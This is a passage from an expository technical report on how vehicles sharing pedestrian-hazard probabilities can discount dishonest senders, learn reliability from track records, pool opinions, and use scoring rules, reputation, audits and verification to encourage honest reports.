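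The receiver often doesn't know the sender's prior, which strongly affects how far a report should move it. Suppose the receiver starts at 5% and the watching car reports 90%. If the watching car also started at 5%, its report carries a likelihood ratio of 171, and the receiver should go to 90% as well. If the watching car started at 0.5%, the receiver should go to about 99%. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that a receiver who multiplies the two sets of odds without removing the sender's prior gets the same result as if it had first blended that prior with its own and then updated on the sender's evidence. They think this can be a sensible compromise when the sender's prior reflects good judgment. It works poorly when both priors come from the same pedestrian counts, because the receiver then counts the rarity of pedestrians twice and reaches 32% instead of 90%. Engineers can avoid the problem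 by having senders transmit the likelihood ratio, or the prior along with the probability.

### When some senders always report a pedestrian

So far the sender has been honest. Return to the plain "present" report and the detector that catches 95% of pedestrians and raises false alarms at 2% of empty crossings. Now suppose that 10% of senders say "present" whatever they see, like the turning car that wants the road to itself, and that the receiver can't tell which senders these are. The probability of hearing "present" is then

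with a pedestrian: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 = 0.955

without one: 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.118

The likelihood ratio drops from 47.5 to 8.1, so the probability of a pedestrian after the report falls from 71% to 30%. In 2,000 approaches, the receiver now hears about 96 true reports and 224 false ones, and dishonest senders account for 190 of the false ones.

A better sensor would hardly help. Let e be the share of senders that make a certain claim regardless of the facts. If the claim is false, the receiver still hears it with probability at least e. If the claim is true, the receiver hears it with probability at most 1. Therefore

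likelihood ratio ≤ 1/e

If 10% of senders always make the claim (e = 10%), the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 10, so replacing the sensor with a flawless one would raise the receiver's probability after the report from 30% to only 34%. Moving from 5% to 95% on a single report requires a ratio of 361, which is impossible if e is more than about 0.28%. The proof assumes that dishonest senders are equally common whether the claim is true or false. If they are more common when it is false, e should be their share in those cases, and the limit is tighter.

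The same limit applies to DNA evidence in forensic science. If one person in a billion would match a sample by coincidence, but the laboratory wrongly reports a match once in a thousand tests, a reported match has a likelihood ratio of about a thousand. In *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*, Thompson, Taroni and Aitken argue that even a small chance of a false positive can matter greatly, and note that some early expert witnesses had called false positives impossible.

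A reported probability should also get less weight if some senders would report it whether or not there is a pedestrian. Suppose an honest sender has a prior of 50%, always reports either 90% or 10%, and is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often there is a pedestrian. It reports 90% nine times in ten when there is a pedestrian and one time in ten when there isn't, so the report is 9 times as likely with a pedestrian as without one. If a tenth of senders always report 90%, that ratio falls to 0.91/0.19, or about 4.8, and a receiver with a prior of 5% should move to 20% instead of 32%.

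### Repeated reports and second witnesses

Repeated agreement can weaken the case for a claim. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) calculated how strongly unanimous witnesses at police line-ups should convince us of a suspect's guilt. They assumed even prior odds of guilt and took error rates from experiments, in which witnesses failed to identify a culprit in 48% of the line-ups that included one. They also assumed a 1% chance that the line-up was biased, in which case 90% of witnesses would pick the suspect, guilty or not. With these figures, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. After about three, further agreement increasingly suggests that the line-up was biased. Gunn and colleagues see similar reasoning behind the Talmudic rule that judges had to acquit a defendant they had unanimously condemned.

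At the crossing, one "present" report puts the probability of a pedestrian at 30%, and two from the same car raise it to 32%, but ten in a row lower it to 25%. An honest detector has about a 40% chance of missing a pedestrian at least once in ten tries, while a dishonest sender always reports "present", so an unbroken run is evidence of dishonesty. If the car instead sent nine "present" reports and one "clear", the receiver could rule out a sender that always reports "present" and should be almost certain that someone is there. These figures assume that the detector's errors are independent across messages. Real detectors tend to repeat their mistakes, and a clever attacker could send an occasional "clear".

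Several independent witnesses can make up for doubt about each one. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensics, gives the example of a witness who tells the truth about the color of a ball five times out of six. On a logarithmic scale, the witness's report has about half the weight of seeing the ball, so two such independent reports carry about as much weight as one direct look. Doubt about witnesses weakens ten weak, independent pieces of evidence less than it weakens one very strong piece. If two cars with unrelated owners both report a pedestrian, each report multiplies the receiver's odds by 8.1, and the receiver's probability rises to about 78%.

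### Reports against the sender's interest

The same 10% of dishonest senders make "clear" rarer but no less informative, because they never say it. The receiver hears "clear" with probability 0.9 × 0.05 when there is a pedestrian and 0.9 × 0.98 when there isn't. The 0.9 cancels, so the ratio of the two is still about 0.05 and the probability of a pedestrian still falls to 0.27%. This calculation supports the earlier advice to believe a turning car that reports an empty crossing.

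In the economics paper *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a firm decides how much to invest after a central bank's report. The report reads "good" three times in four when conditions are good and one time in four when they are bad. If good and bad conditions are equally likely beforehand, either report is right 75% of the time. If there is also a one in three chance that a politician who wants investment controls the report and always makes it "good", a good report is right only 62.5% of the time, but a bad report is still right 75% of the time because the politician would never have sent it.

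All this holds only while no dishonest sender has a reason to say "clear", as an attacker who wants a collision would.

### False "clear" reports

Suppose instead that a share e of senders always say "clear". After hearing it, the receiver's odds of a pedestrian are

(1/19) × [0.05(1 − e) + e] / [0.98(1 − e) + e]

The car should brake once these odds exceed 1 to 100, which happens when e is above about 14%. Below that share, driving on after "clear" is still the better choice. With e at 10%, the probability of a pedestrian after "clear" is 0.77%, nearly three times what it is with honest senders, and the expected loss per approach rises from 0.27 to 0.74. Always braking has an expected loss of 0.95, so dishonest senders remove about 70% of the benefit of listening.

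The 14% figure depends heavily on how much worse a missed pedestrian is than a needless brake. The running case treats one missed pedestrian as equal to 100 needless brakes. If it were equal to 300, the car should brake when just 1.3% of senders are dishonest. At 1,000, the car should brake even if every sender is honest, because the detector misses too many people.

An attacker could also lie only when someone is on the crossing. The switching point stays at about 14%, but this attacker is much harder to detect because it reports accurately on the 95% of approaches where the crossing is empty.

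### Learning reliability from a track record

Until now the error rates and the share of dishonest senders were given. In practice a receiver has to estimate them from past reports that it could later compare with the facts. The standard tool is the Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a proportion, such as the share m of pedestrians that a sender fails to report. A Beta(a, b) distribution has a density proportional to

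m^(a−1) × (1 − m)^(b−1)

and a mean of a/(a + b). Each missed pedestrian multiplies the density by m and each reported one multiplies it by 1 − m, so updating means adding 1 to a for a miss or to b for a success. Beta(1, 1) treats all values of m as equally likely and is a common starting point.

Suppose the receiver starts with a uniform prior and has seen the sender face 20 pedestrians and miss one. Its distribution for the miss rate is then Beta(2, 20), with a mean of 2/22, or 9%. Over 380 empty crossings the sender raised 8 false alarms, so the mean false alarm rate is 9/382, or 2.4%. For a single decision, the receiver needs only these two means and the share of crossings with a pedestrian, which is 5% here. After the sender reports "clear", the probability of a pedestrian is about 0.5%, so the car can drive on.

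The receiver should count misses and false alarms separately. A sender that always reports "clear" is right on 95% of approaches at this crossing, close to the honest detector's 98%, but its reports are worthless because they never change. Separate counts also show how slowly useful evidence builds up. If the false alarm rate stays at 2%, a new sender has to report four pedestrians without a miss before the receiver should act on its "clear". Pedestrians are present at one approach in twenty, so this takes about 80 approaches.

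An estimate based on a long record changes slowly when a sender becomes unreliable. With the record of 20 pedestrians, three more misses in a row push the miss rate to 20%, and the car should go back to braking. With a record ten times as long and the same error rates, it would take 33 misses in a row. Many schemes for estimating trust between vehicles therefore give observations less weight as they age.

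Agents can share records by adding their counts, provided they observed different events. Pettigrew and Weisberg give the example of two people who each start with a uniform distribution and privately flip the same coin 20 times. One gets 5 heads and the other 15. Averaging their distributions produces a curve with two humps, near a quarter and three quarters, though 20 heads in 40 flips suggests a fair coin. Multiplying the two curves gives the correct single hump at one half.

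### When the stakes rise

A Beta count assumes that the sender's error rate stays the same regardless of the stakes. That may hold for a sensor, but not for a sender that chooses when to lie. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models an agent who must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. The other agent can build a reputation by behaving reliably, and in some situations it then benefits from exploiting that reputation.

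Suppose 80% of senders are honest, 10% always lie, and 10% report accurately until a lie would cause a serious crash. A long, accurate record rules out the senders who always lie, which leaves a 10/90, or 11%, chance that the sender is waiting to lie. That is lower than the initial 20% chance of dishonesty, but more accurate reports won't reduce it further, because honest senders and those waiting to lie produce the same record. A Beta count over that record would put the error rate close to zero.

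The political scientist Axelrod (1979) made a similar argument about governments. Using a means of surprise, such as a broken code, often reveals it to the opponent, so a rational actor may save it for a more important event. He concluded that leaders may be overconfident in predicting opponents just when the stakes get large, and that better observation technology may increase the potential for deception.

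An agent's record in low-stakes cases is some evidence of how it will act in high-stakes ones if a dishonest agent would already have been tempted to cheat. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, study a repeated game where the receiver's motives are uncertain, rather than the sender's. A biased receiver can follow the sender's wishes now to get good information later, or do what it prefers and permanently lose the sender's trust. When the potential conflict is large, the best arrangement for both sides starts with small stakes and raises them. At each step the biased receiver is indifferent between the two choices and sometimes does what it prefers, so each act of restraint is evidence of good faith. Stakes in traffic don't rise in steps like this, but a receiver at the crossing can at least give little weight to accurate reports made when no one stood to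 gain from a lie.

### Averaging compared with treating the report as data

Many systems skip these models and combine probabilities by a fixed formula, known as an opinion pool. A linear pool averages the probabilities. A logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the odds, which amounts to taking the geometric mean of the odds. A third formula multiplies the odds. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, defend it as a shortcut for people who can't carry out a full Bayesian calculation. For two probabilities p and q it gives

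pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

The table compares receivers that use the three formulas with one that first removes the sender's prior. In the first row, the receiver has no evidence of its own. In the other two rows, each car has independent evidence.

| Probabilities held | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Odds multiplied | Sender's prior removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver 5%; sender 90%, prior 50% | 47.5% | 41% | 32% | 32% |
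| Both 90%, priors 50% | 90% | 90% | 99% | 99% |
| Both 20%, priors 5% | 20% | 20% | 6% | 54% |

The second row shows what Easwaran and colleagues call synergy. Two independent reasons to expect a pedestrian should leave the receiver more confident than either reason alone, but an average can't exceed the higher report. In the third row, each car has gone from 5% to 20%, so each has found fairly strong evidence of a pedestrian. Multiplying the odds without removing the prior gives only about 6%, because the formula treats any report below 50% as evidence against a pedestrian.

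Averages do have practical advantages. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) reports that linear pooling frequently outperforms more sophisticated methods, which tend to overfit, and that logarithmic pooling typically does better still on real data. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) notes that if a logarithmic pool's weights add up to one and everyone learns the same new fact, updating before pooling gives the same result as updating afterwards. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) report in *Forecasting* that the top entries in a major forecasting competition combined several methods, and that combining helps most when the methods' errors are not highly correlated.

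None of this research requires the formulas to withstand a dishonest sender. Suppose the approaching car glimpses movement and puts the probability of a hazard at 50%, but a compromised sender reports one in a million. A logarithmic pool with equal weights gives 0.1%, so the car drives on, while a linear pool gives 25%, so it brakes. But at the usual prior of 5%, a linear pool can never go below 2.5%, which is still high enough to make the car brake after every honest "clear". The mixture model avoids both faults. If 10% of senders always give a false all-clear, the likelihood ratio can't fall below 0.1, so a receiver that saw movement stays above 9%, while one that starts at 5% can still drop below its braking threshold.

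*Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) notes that no pooling function is uniformly best. It describes a "supra-Bayesian" alternative, a general form of Morris's approach, in which the receiver treats every agent's stated probabilities as observations. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) points out that the receiver must then specify how probable every combination of reports would be. *Combining Expert Judgments*, which builds on Morris's framework, proves a simpler rule for a single calibrated expert, which is to multiply the expert's assessment by one's own prior. *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* objects that such a rule cannot account for dependence between the two opinions, and that calibrating the expert properly requires the hard modeling the rule was meant to avoid. For two cars and a yes-or-no question, that modeling task is small enough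 for engineers to do in advance.

### When to adopt the sender's probability outright

The receiver is right to copy a report of 90% if, given everything else it knows, a pedestrian is there on 90% of the occasions when the sender reports 90%. Philosophers call this condition Reflection. At the crossing, it holds if the sender is honest, is calibrated at crossings with this 5% base rate, and has accounted for everything relevant that the receiver knows. It fails for the sender that started at 50%, or if the receiver has seen something the sender hasn't.

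Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues argue in *Deference Done Better* (2021) that Reflection demands too much, because it can't hold for a "modest" expert, one that is not certain its own opinion is the expert one. They propose that deferring to an expert means preferring to make any decision with the expert's probabilities instead of one's own. They prove that this is equivalent to Total Trust, which requires one's own estimate of any quantity to be at least t after learning that the expert's estimate is at least t.

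One of their examples applies to the crossing. Suppose there are four equally likely situations, with a pedestrian in the first two. The sender reports a 100% chance of a pedestrian in the first, 60% in the second and third, and 0% in the fourth. A pedestrian is present in only half the cases where it reports 60%, so the receiver shouldn't copy that number. But if the receiver's only other option is to stick with its own estimate of 50%, it should use the sender's numbers. If it brakes whenever the report is 60% or more, there will be a pedestrian two out of every three times it brakes, compared with one in two if it always brakes.

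Dorst and colleagues also rule out experts whose opinions run against the facts. Suppose a sender reports a 20% chance of a pedestrian when there is one and 80% when there isn't. This sender satisfies New Reflection, an earlier, weaker principle under which the receiver should adopt the opinion the expert would have on learning that it was the expert. But the receiver would lose every bet it made using the sender's numbers. It could still learn the truth by taking 20% as a sign of a pedestrian and 80% as a sign of none, so a report can be valuable evidence even when the receiver shouldn't defer to its source at all.

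Deferring to a sender's probability differs from handing over the decision, as in Dessein's model, where the sender acts on its own preferences. A receiver that defers to the probability still makes the decision, based on that probability and on how bad each outcome would be for it. The theory of deference concerns what the expert believes, but a sender whose interests differ from the receiver's may report a different probability.

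### What the agreement theorem assumes

One might expect the two cars to agree after they exchange probabilities and each gives weight to the other's. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people with the same prior must assign the same probability to an event if their probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that each knows both numbers, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

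The proof starts with the smallest set of possible situations that the two people commonly know to contain the true one. The first person's information divides this set into pieces, and the probability of the event is the same in every piece, since otherwise that probability would not be common knowledge. It must therefore also be the event's probability over the whole set. The same holds for the second person. Under a shared prior, the event has only one probability given this set, so the two people's probabilities are equal.

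Two cars can know each other's probabilities and still disagree, as an example from Aumann shows when applied to the crossing. There are four equally likely situations, and a pedestrian is present in the first and fourth. Car A can tell only whether the situation is one of the first two or one of the last two. Car B can tell only whether it is the fourth. In the first situation, A puts the probability of a pedestrian at 50% and B puts it at 33%. When A announces 50%, B learns nothing, because A would announce that in every situation. When B announces 33%, A can rule out the fourth situation. If A had known it was in one of the last two, it would now know there was no pedestrian and announce 0%. It repeats 50% instead, so B rules out the third situation and moves to 50% too.

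The last step depends on A's honesty. In the third situation, A knows that the crossing is empty. If A wants B to brake, it can still repeat "50%", and B will raise its probability from 33% to 50%. Aumann mentions the assumption in passing when he writes that the two agents' posteriors become common knowledge if they tell each other what they are and "trust each other".

The number of observations behind a report can also matter. In another of Aumann's examples, two people with a uniform prior toss the same coin, and one reports a two-thirds chance of heads on the next toss. That person may have seen one head in one toss (a Beta mean of 2/3) or three heads in four (4/6). A listener who doesn't know how many tosses the other made may reasonably give more weight to their own tosses. The theorem implies that the two will agree if they keep exchanging revised probabilities, but between two cars,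 each round takes time that a driver may not have.

Without a common prior, two agents may disagree even if both are completely honest. The sender that started at 50% and the receiver that started at 5% can share all their evidence, agree that it has a likelihood ratio of 9, and still end up at 90% and 32%. Aumann discusses the economist John Harsanyi's view that people with the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Two cars from different manufacturers may not have a common prior unless a standard supplies one, for instance by giving both the same pedestrian counts for the crossing.

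## What gives a sender a reason to report honestly?

A receiver can correct for a sender's prior or a known bias, but not for a lie it has no reason to suspect. It may do better to change what the sender gains or loses by its report, so that the sender is better off being honest. This is hardest when two cars can do little to punish each other and may never meet again under the same identities.

### Paying for accuracy

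Suppose a road operator pays the watching car according to how accurate its stated probability turns out to be. Let r be the probability it reports, and let x be 1 if there was a pedestrian and 0 if there wasn't. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts, is the squared error (r − x)². If the operator pays 1 − (r − x)² and the sender's true belief is p, the sender's expected payment is

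1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and the payment is highest when r = p. Economists call a payment rule proper if an honest report is optimal whatever the sender believes.

This assumes that the sender cares only about its average payment. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give the example of an analyst who thinks a project has a 75% chance of success and receives 100 times the payment above. An honest report earns 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. Reporting 50% earns 75 either way, and a sufficiently risk-averse analyst will prefer that. Liu and Saona show how to adjust the payments to correct for this, but the payer has to know how risk averse the sender is.

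The sender also needs a reason to look. If pedestrians are present on 5% of approaches, a car that always reports 5% without using its sensors has an expected reward of 0.9525, so perfect sight would add only 0.0475. The honest detector from earlier adds about 0.031. If rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the rule that gives the strongest incentive to look can be one that distinguishes reports only by whether they are above or below the prior. For a sender indifferent to risk, this rule raises the detector's gain to about 0.047. But it gives the same reward for a report of 10% as for one of 90%, so a sender that has looked has no reason to report which it believes.

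### When the sender gains from the braking

Now suppose the sender gains 1 whenever the other car brakes, and the operator multiplies the accuracy payment by 25. The receiver adopts the reported probability and brakes if it is at least t. A sender whose belief p is below t can make the car brake by reporting t, which is the smallest exaggeration that works. This lowers its expected payment by 25(t − p)², so the lie pays if

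25(t − p)² < 1, that is, t − p < 0.2

The sender therefore misreports whenever its belief is less than 20 percentage points below the threshold t. If t is 50%, it reports every belief between 30% and 50% as 50%. For a gain g and a weight w, this range is √(g/w) wide, so halving it requires four times the weight, and no finite weight eliminates it.

The approaching car's threshold is just under 1%, so every belief that should let it drive on is within 0.2 of the threshold. A sender that is certain the crossing is empty would still report 1%. To deter this, the weight would have to be at least 101², or about 10,200. The Brier score barely distinguishes 0% from 1%, but that difference decides whether the car brakes. The receiver could disregard reports exactly at the threshold, but a sender that expected this would report a higher number.

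Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, removes the motive by deducting the sender's stake in the decision from its payment. In the example, the sender would receive

25[1 − (r − x)²] − 1 if the car brakes

25[1 − (r − x)²] if it drives on

Braking is worth 1 to the sender, so the sender's total is the same in both cases and its report affects that total only through accuracy. Boutilier proves that every proper payment rule for an expert with a stake is an ordinary proper score minus that stake. The sender doesn't need to know the braking threshold, as long as it can check afterwards what the car did.

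The receiver, however, must know what each decision is worth to the sender under each outcome. If it knows these values to within δ, the sender can gain at most 2δ by misreporting, or δ if the receiver consistently uses, for example, the lowest plausible values. Suppose the receiver knows that the sender gains nothing when the car drives on, but may misjudge the sender's gain from braking by up to 0.25. The sender could still misreport beliefs within √(0.25/25), or 0.1, of the threshold, which is half the original range.

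The turning car may also prefer to say nothing, because at the busier crossing the approaching car brakes by default, which is what the turning car wants. The cheapest of Boutilier's rules that would make it worth the turning car's while to take part pays it 1 whenever the approaching car drives on and nothing when it brakes. This leaves the turning car indifferent between lying and telling the truth. With honest reports, the approaching car would drive on at 93% of approaches and so pay 0.93 on average, but its expected loss would fall by only 0.68, from 0.95 to 0.27. If the payments and losses are in the same money, the approaching car should brake every time instead. Paying for honesty makes sense here only if the turning car's stake is less than about 73% of the loss from a needless brake.

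The operator also has to score something that the receiver's response does not change. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) examines forecasts that affect their own outcomes. "A collision is likely" is such a forecast, because if the receiving car trusts the warning, it will brake and the warning will look wrong. The operator can instead score reports of whether a pedestrian is present, which braking doesn't change.

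Accuracy payments can work between strangers who meet once if the operator settles them automatically and later learns the facts. If the payments never fall below zero, the sender never has a debt to escape by changing identity. But an owner with many identities could collect many times at the same crossing by reporting 5% from each. Boutilier's deduction is harder to use with strangers because the receiver would have to know what the other car stands to gain, and an attacker's stake could be anything.

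### When lying has a cost

Some lies are costly in themselves. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* mentions the chance of a penalty after an audit, the effort of falsifying evidence, and people's dislike of lying. To see what such a cost changes, return to the sender that knows the best reduction in speed, θ, and wants the receiver to slow by b more. Let m be the reduction it reports and λ the weight of the lying cost:

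sender's loss = (a − θ − b)² + λ(m − θ)²

Suppose the receiver can work out θ from the message. By passing for a sender with a slightly higher θ, the sender reduces its first loss at a rate of 2b. If reports rise one for one with θ, the cost of lying grows at a rate of 2λ(m − θ). The two balance when

m − θ = b/λ

For b = 0.1 and λ = 1, a sender that sees an empty crossing tells the truth. As θ rises, the exaggeration grows towards 5 km/h, or towards 20 km/h if λ = 1/4. The sender can't simply stop exaggerating, because the receiver would subtract the expected exaggeration from an honest number too and slow down too little.

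Without lying costs, this sender could convey only "slow a little" or "slow a lot". With them, the receiver can recover θ exactly over much of the range, except at the top, where the sender runs out of larger numbers, as it did with naive receivers. With λ = 1 this happens by 45 km/h, and senders with different high values of θ then send the same messages. Reports approach the truth as the cost grows, and more senders share the highest messages as it shrinks. When the cost is not too small, listening to the sender can be better than handing it the decision, even if their interests are close. In Dessein's model, which has no lying costs, handing over the decision is better when interests are close.

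A weak penalty for lying can hurt the sender more than a strong one, because the sender exaggerates more. It exaggerates by about b/λ, so it loses about λ(b/λ)², or b²/λ. With b = 0.1, reducing λ from 1 to 1/4 makes the exaggeration four times as large and raises the loss from 0.01 to 0.04.

Designers might want to combine a statement that can carry a penalty, such as a detailed number, with one that carries none, such as a plain "slow a lot". *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) analyzes this combination when the penalty comes from departing from a private reference point, which may be inaccurate. An analyst's valuation model is one example of a reference point, and a car's own detector output would be another. The sender first picks a penalty-free label for the general range, then gives a number that carries a penalty if it departs from the reference.

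Sending a label and a number together helps when interests differ moderately but hurts when they are close. In a numerical example where the sender's bias is half a standard deviation of the unknown quantity, both sides do better with the combination than with either alone. Bertomeu proves that both do better with labels alone when the bias is small enough. Labels sent alone are already narrow in that case, so the number adds little. It also makes the higher label more attractive to a sender near the boundary, and the labels have to become wider to keep that sender honest. The harm is slight, though, and in Bertomeu's illustration the number increases the receiver's loss by roughly a hundredth. Two cars with nearly the same interests therefore have little to lose by including the number, and may gain a good deal if their interests differ more than expected.

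A fine or the effort of falsifying evidence can deter a sender from lying to a stranger, but a fine matters only if someone can collect it. Falsifying evidence takes effort even in a single encounter, and faking a consistent stretch of sensor data takes more work than sending a false "pedestrian" report. But an attacker who has written the software once can reuse it with almost no extra effort.

### Reputation

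A sender that expects more encounters has something to lose. Suppose being believed is worth v per encounter, and after each one there is a probability s that another will follow. If a discovered lie ends all trust, the sender stays honest as long as its gain g from lying satisfies

g ≤ v(s + s² + s³ + …) = vs/(1 − s)

For v = 1 and s = 0.9, the limit is 9. The sender will report accurately through any number of encounters where a lie would gain it less than 9, then lie when one would gain it 10. Sobel describes this as cashing in on a reputation. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study secret sources of intelligence, note that in such models the sender typically builds trust early and exploits it later. A good reputation therefore protects the receiver mainly in encounters where the receiver has least to lose.

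If s is zero, the limit is also zero, and reputation gives the sender no reason to report honestly. But reputation can still work when the receivers change, as long as the sender keeps interacting. In *A Reputation for Honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020) consider a long-lived player that announces what it intends to do to a series of opponents who each play briefly. The long-lived player can secure a high payoff by building a reputation for keeping its word. The same mechanism could work between two cars that have never met if receivers shared their records and each record stayed linked to its sender.

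A sender has less reason to report honestly if it can start again under a new name, because it then loses only the benefit of being trusted until receivers trust that name. If that takes five encounters, the limit in the example falls from 9 to about 3.7, and if receivers trust newcomers at once, it falls to zero. Earlier, a newcomer needed about 80 approaches before the receiver should act on its "clear". A wait that long would restore almost the full limit of 9, but receivers would also ignore every honest newcomer until the wait ended.

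A lasting reputation doesn't guarantee honest reports either. *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (Pei, 2020) models a patient sender whose receivers don't know how much it dislikes lying. If the strongest dislike they think possible roughly offsets what the sender gains from lying, the sender can do almost as well as if it had committed in advance to its best reporting policy. At the quieter crossing, 1,000 approaches include 5 pedestrians. A turning car could commit to reporting all 5 and adding 500 false alarms. The probability of a pedestrian after "present" would be 5/505, or 1/101, which is just enough to make braking worthwhile. The approaching car would brake on about half of its approaches, though only one in 200 has a pedestrian.

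Concern for reputation can also make an honest sender lie. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) describes an adviser who wants exactly what the decision maker wants but fears looking biased. If she cares enough about her reputation, her advice conveys nothing. Receivers at the crossing could create the same problem by trusting turning cars less when they report pedestrians. An honest turning car would then have a reason not to report a pedestrian it was unsure about.

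### Audits and penalties

An audit compares a report with the facts after the event. Let q be the probability of an audit, g the gain from a successful lie and P the penalty. If an audited liar loses its gain and also pays the penalty, lying doesn't pay when

(1 − q)g − qP ≤ 0, that is, q ≥ g/(g + P)

With a gain g of 1 and a penalty P of 9, auditing one report in ten is enough to remove the incentive to lie, provided a caught sender also loses the gain. But the turning car has already made its turn by the time anyone audits its report. If nobody can take the gain back, the condition becomes g − qP ≤ 0, so the audit rate q must be at least g/P, which is one in nine here. This changes the required rate little when the penalty is heavy, but if the penalty is smaller than the gain, even auditing every report is not enough.

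| Penalty, for a gain of 1 | Audit rate needed if the liar loses the gain | Audit rate needed if the liar keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1% | 1% |
| 9 | 10% | 11% |
| 4 | 20% | 25% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 67% | No rate is enough |

The bottom rows describe the usual situation between strangers. If a sender can discard its identity, the penalty is at most the cost of getting a new one. Requiring a deposit before a report counts would solve this, because the operator could keep the money whatever name the sender used next. It would not deter an attacker using someone else's car, since the owner would lose the deposit.

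In theory, penalties should be as large as possible, provided an audit can tell a lie from a mistake. Erlanson and Kleiner (2020) explain why in *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions*. If the threat works, nobody lies, so nobody is penalized and the size of the penalty does no harm. But an audit that only looked for a pedestrian would also punish the honest detector for its 38 false alarms in 2,000 approaches. An honest sender facing a heavy penalty might then keep quiet whenever it was unsure.

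Small exaggerations are also harder to prove than large ones, so *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* assumes that the chance of catching a misreport grows with the distance between the sender's belief and its report. If that chance is the squared distance, the expected loss from a penalty of 25 is 25(r − p)². The sender lost the same amount under the weighted Brier score, so a sender that keeps its gain of 1 will still misreport any belief less than 0.2 below the threshold.

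### Withholding what the sender wants

A receiver that can check a claim before acting doesn't need fines, because it can refuse what a liar asked for. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) studies a case where someone has one item to give away, several agents want it, and the giver can't charge or pay them. Each agent alone knows how much the giver would gain by choosing that agent, but the giver can check at a cost.

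Their solution is a favored-agent mechanism. Suppose a junction controller must choose which of two cars crosses first. The benefit of letting either car go first is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each check reduces the total benefit by 0.08. The controller names one car as the favorite. If the other car claims a benefit below a set threshold, the controller lets the favorite go first without checking either car. If the claim is above the threshold, the controller checks whichever car made the higher claim and lets it go first only if the claim is true.

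Neither car can gain by lying. A rival whose value is below the threshold gets nothing if it tells the truth, and if it exaggerates, it fails the check. The favorite's claim matters only when the rival's claim is above the threshold, and then the favorite can't win by exaggerating either.

At the best threshold T, the controller does equally well by sending the favorite unchecked or by making a check. With these values, T²/2 = 0.08, so T = 0.4. The controller then gets an average benefit of about 0.61 after subtracting the loss from checking, compared with 0.59 if it always checked the higher claim and 0.5 if it never checked. Other things being equal, the favorite should be the car whose check reduces the benefit most, because the controller checks the favorite least often. A car is also a better favorite if its value is high on average and fairly predictable.

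Erlanson and Kleiner similarly conclude that, when a yes-or-no decision affects several agents, the decision-maker should check a claim only if it would change the decision. The car brakes by default at the busier crossing, so this rule would mean checking "clear" but not "present".

The approaching car may also want advice on which option to choose. Suppose its street is blocked and only one of ten side roads is open. Inspecting them one by one is slow, but another car has seen them all and can name one to inspect. Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation with Costly Inspection*, show that relying only on one's own search can do arbitrarily badly in such cases. Always asking for a proposal and inspecting it can also do arbitrarily badly, because an inspection may take more effort than it is worth. If advice is free, the receiver should decide in advance between accepting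 a proposal only if it passes inspection and picking the option with the best average value without inspecting anything. The better of these two policies achieves at least a third of what the best possible policy would, and at least half if every option takes the same effort to inspect.

These mechanisms suit one-off encounters better than fines or reputation do, since a liar fails to get what it wants and a new identity doesn't help. The receiver of advice also doesn't need to know the sender's preferences, as it would with Boutilier's payments. But Ben-Porath and colleagues assume that checks always reveal the truth, and all these checks must finish before the decision. Refusal also deters only a sender that wants something from the receiver. Hajiaghayi and colleagues assume that the sender never prefers that the receiver choose nothing, but an attacker who wanted to delay the car could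 propose a closed road every time and make the car spend time checking it.

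## How do people and language models behave as senders and receivers?

Researchers have tested the Crawford–Sobel model in the laboratory by having people play the sender and the receiver. The model predicts that the sender will reveal only which of a few broad intervals the true value lies in, with fewer intervals as the gap between the two players' interests widens. Cai and Wang, in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2006), found that senders do convey less as the gap widens, but consistently more than the most informative equilibrium allows. Receivers also rely on the messages more than they would in that equilibrium. Average payoffs for both sides were still very close to the predicted ones.

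*Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025) reports that 25 years of experiments support the predicted decline in information but give little or no support to the main prediction about what people send and do. *Cheap Talk Games* (Hsieh and Wang, 2016) reports overcommunication again among Taiwanese subjects.

One explanation is that people reason only a few steps ahead. A sender who expects the receiver to correct for exaggeration will exaggerate more, but this rules out exact reports only if both sides continue the reasoning indefinitely. A sender who stops after a step or two reports an inflated number that still rises and falls with the true value, so the receiver can reasonably rely on it after subtracting the typical exaggeration.

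### People sharing what they saw

Two people who want the same outcome can still misjudge how much weight each other's report deserves. In *Optimally Interacting Minds* (2010), Bahador Bahrami and colleagues showed pairs of people two brief displays, one containing a faint target. Each person first decided alone which display had the target. If they disagreed, they talked it over and gave a joint answer. Pairs whose members were about equally sensitive to the target did better together than their better member did alone, even without being told whether their answers were right. When the members' sensitivity was very unequal, the pair did worse than its better member alone.

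A simple model accounts for both results. Each person conveys a confidence, which is the strength of the signal relative to the noise in that person's own vision, and the pair goes with the more confident member. If s₁ and s₂ are the two people's sensitivities,

pair's sensitivity = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

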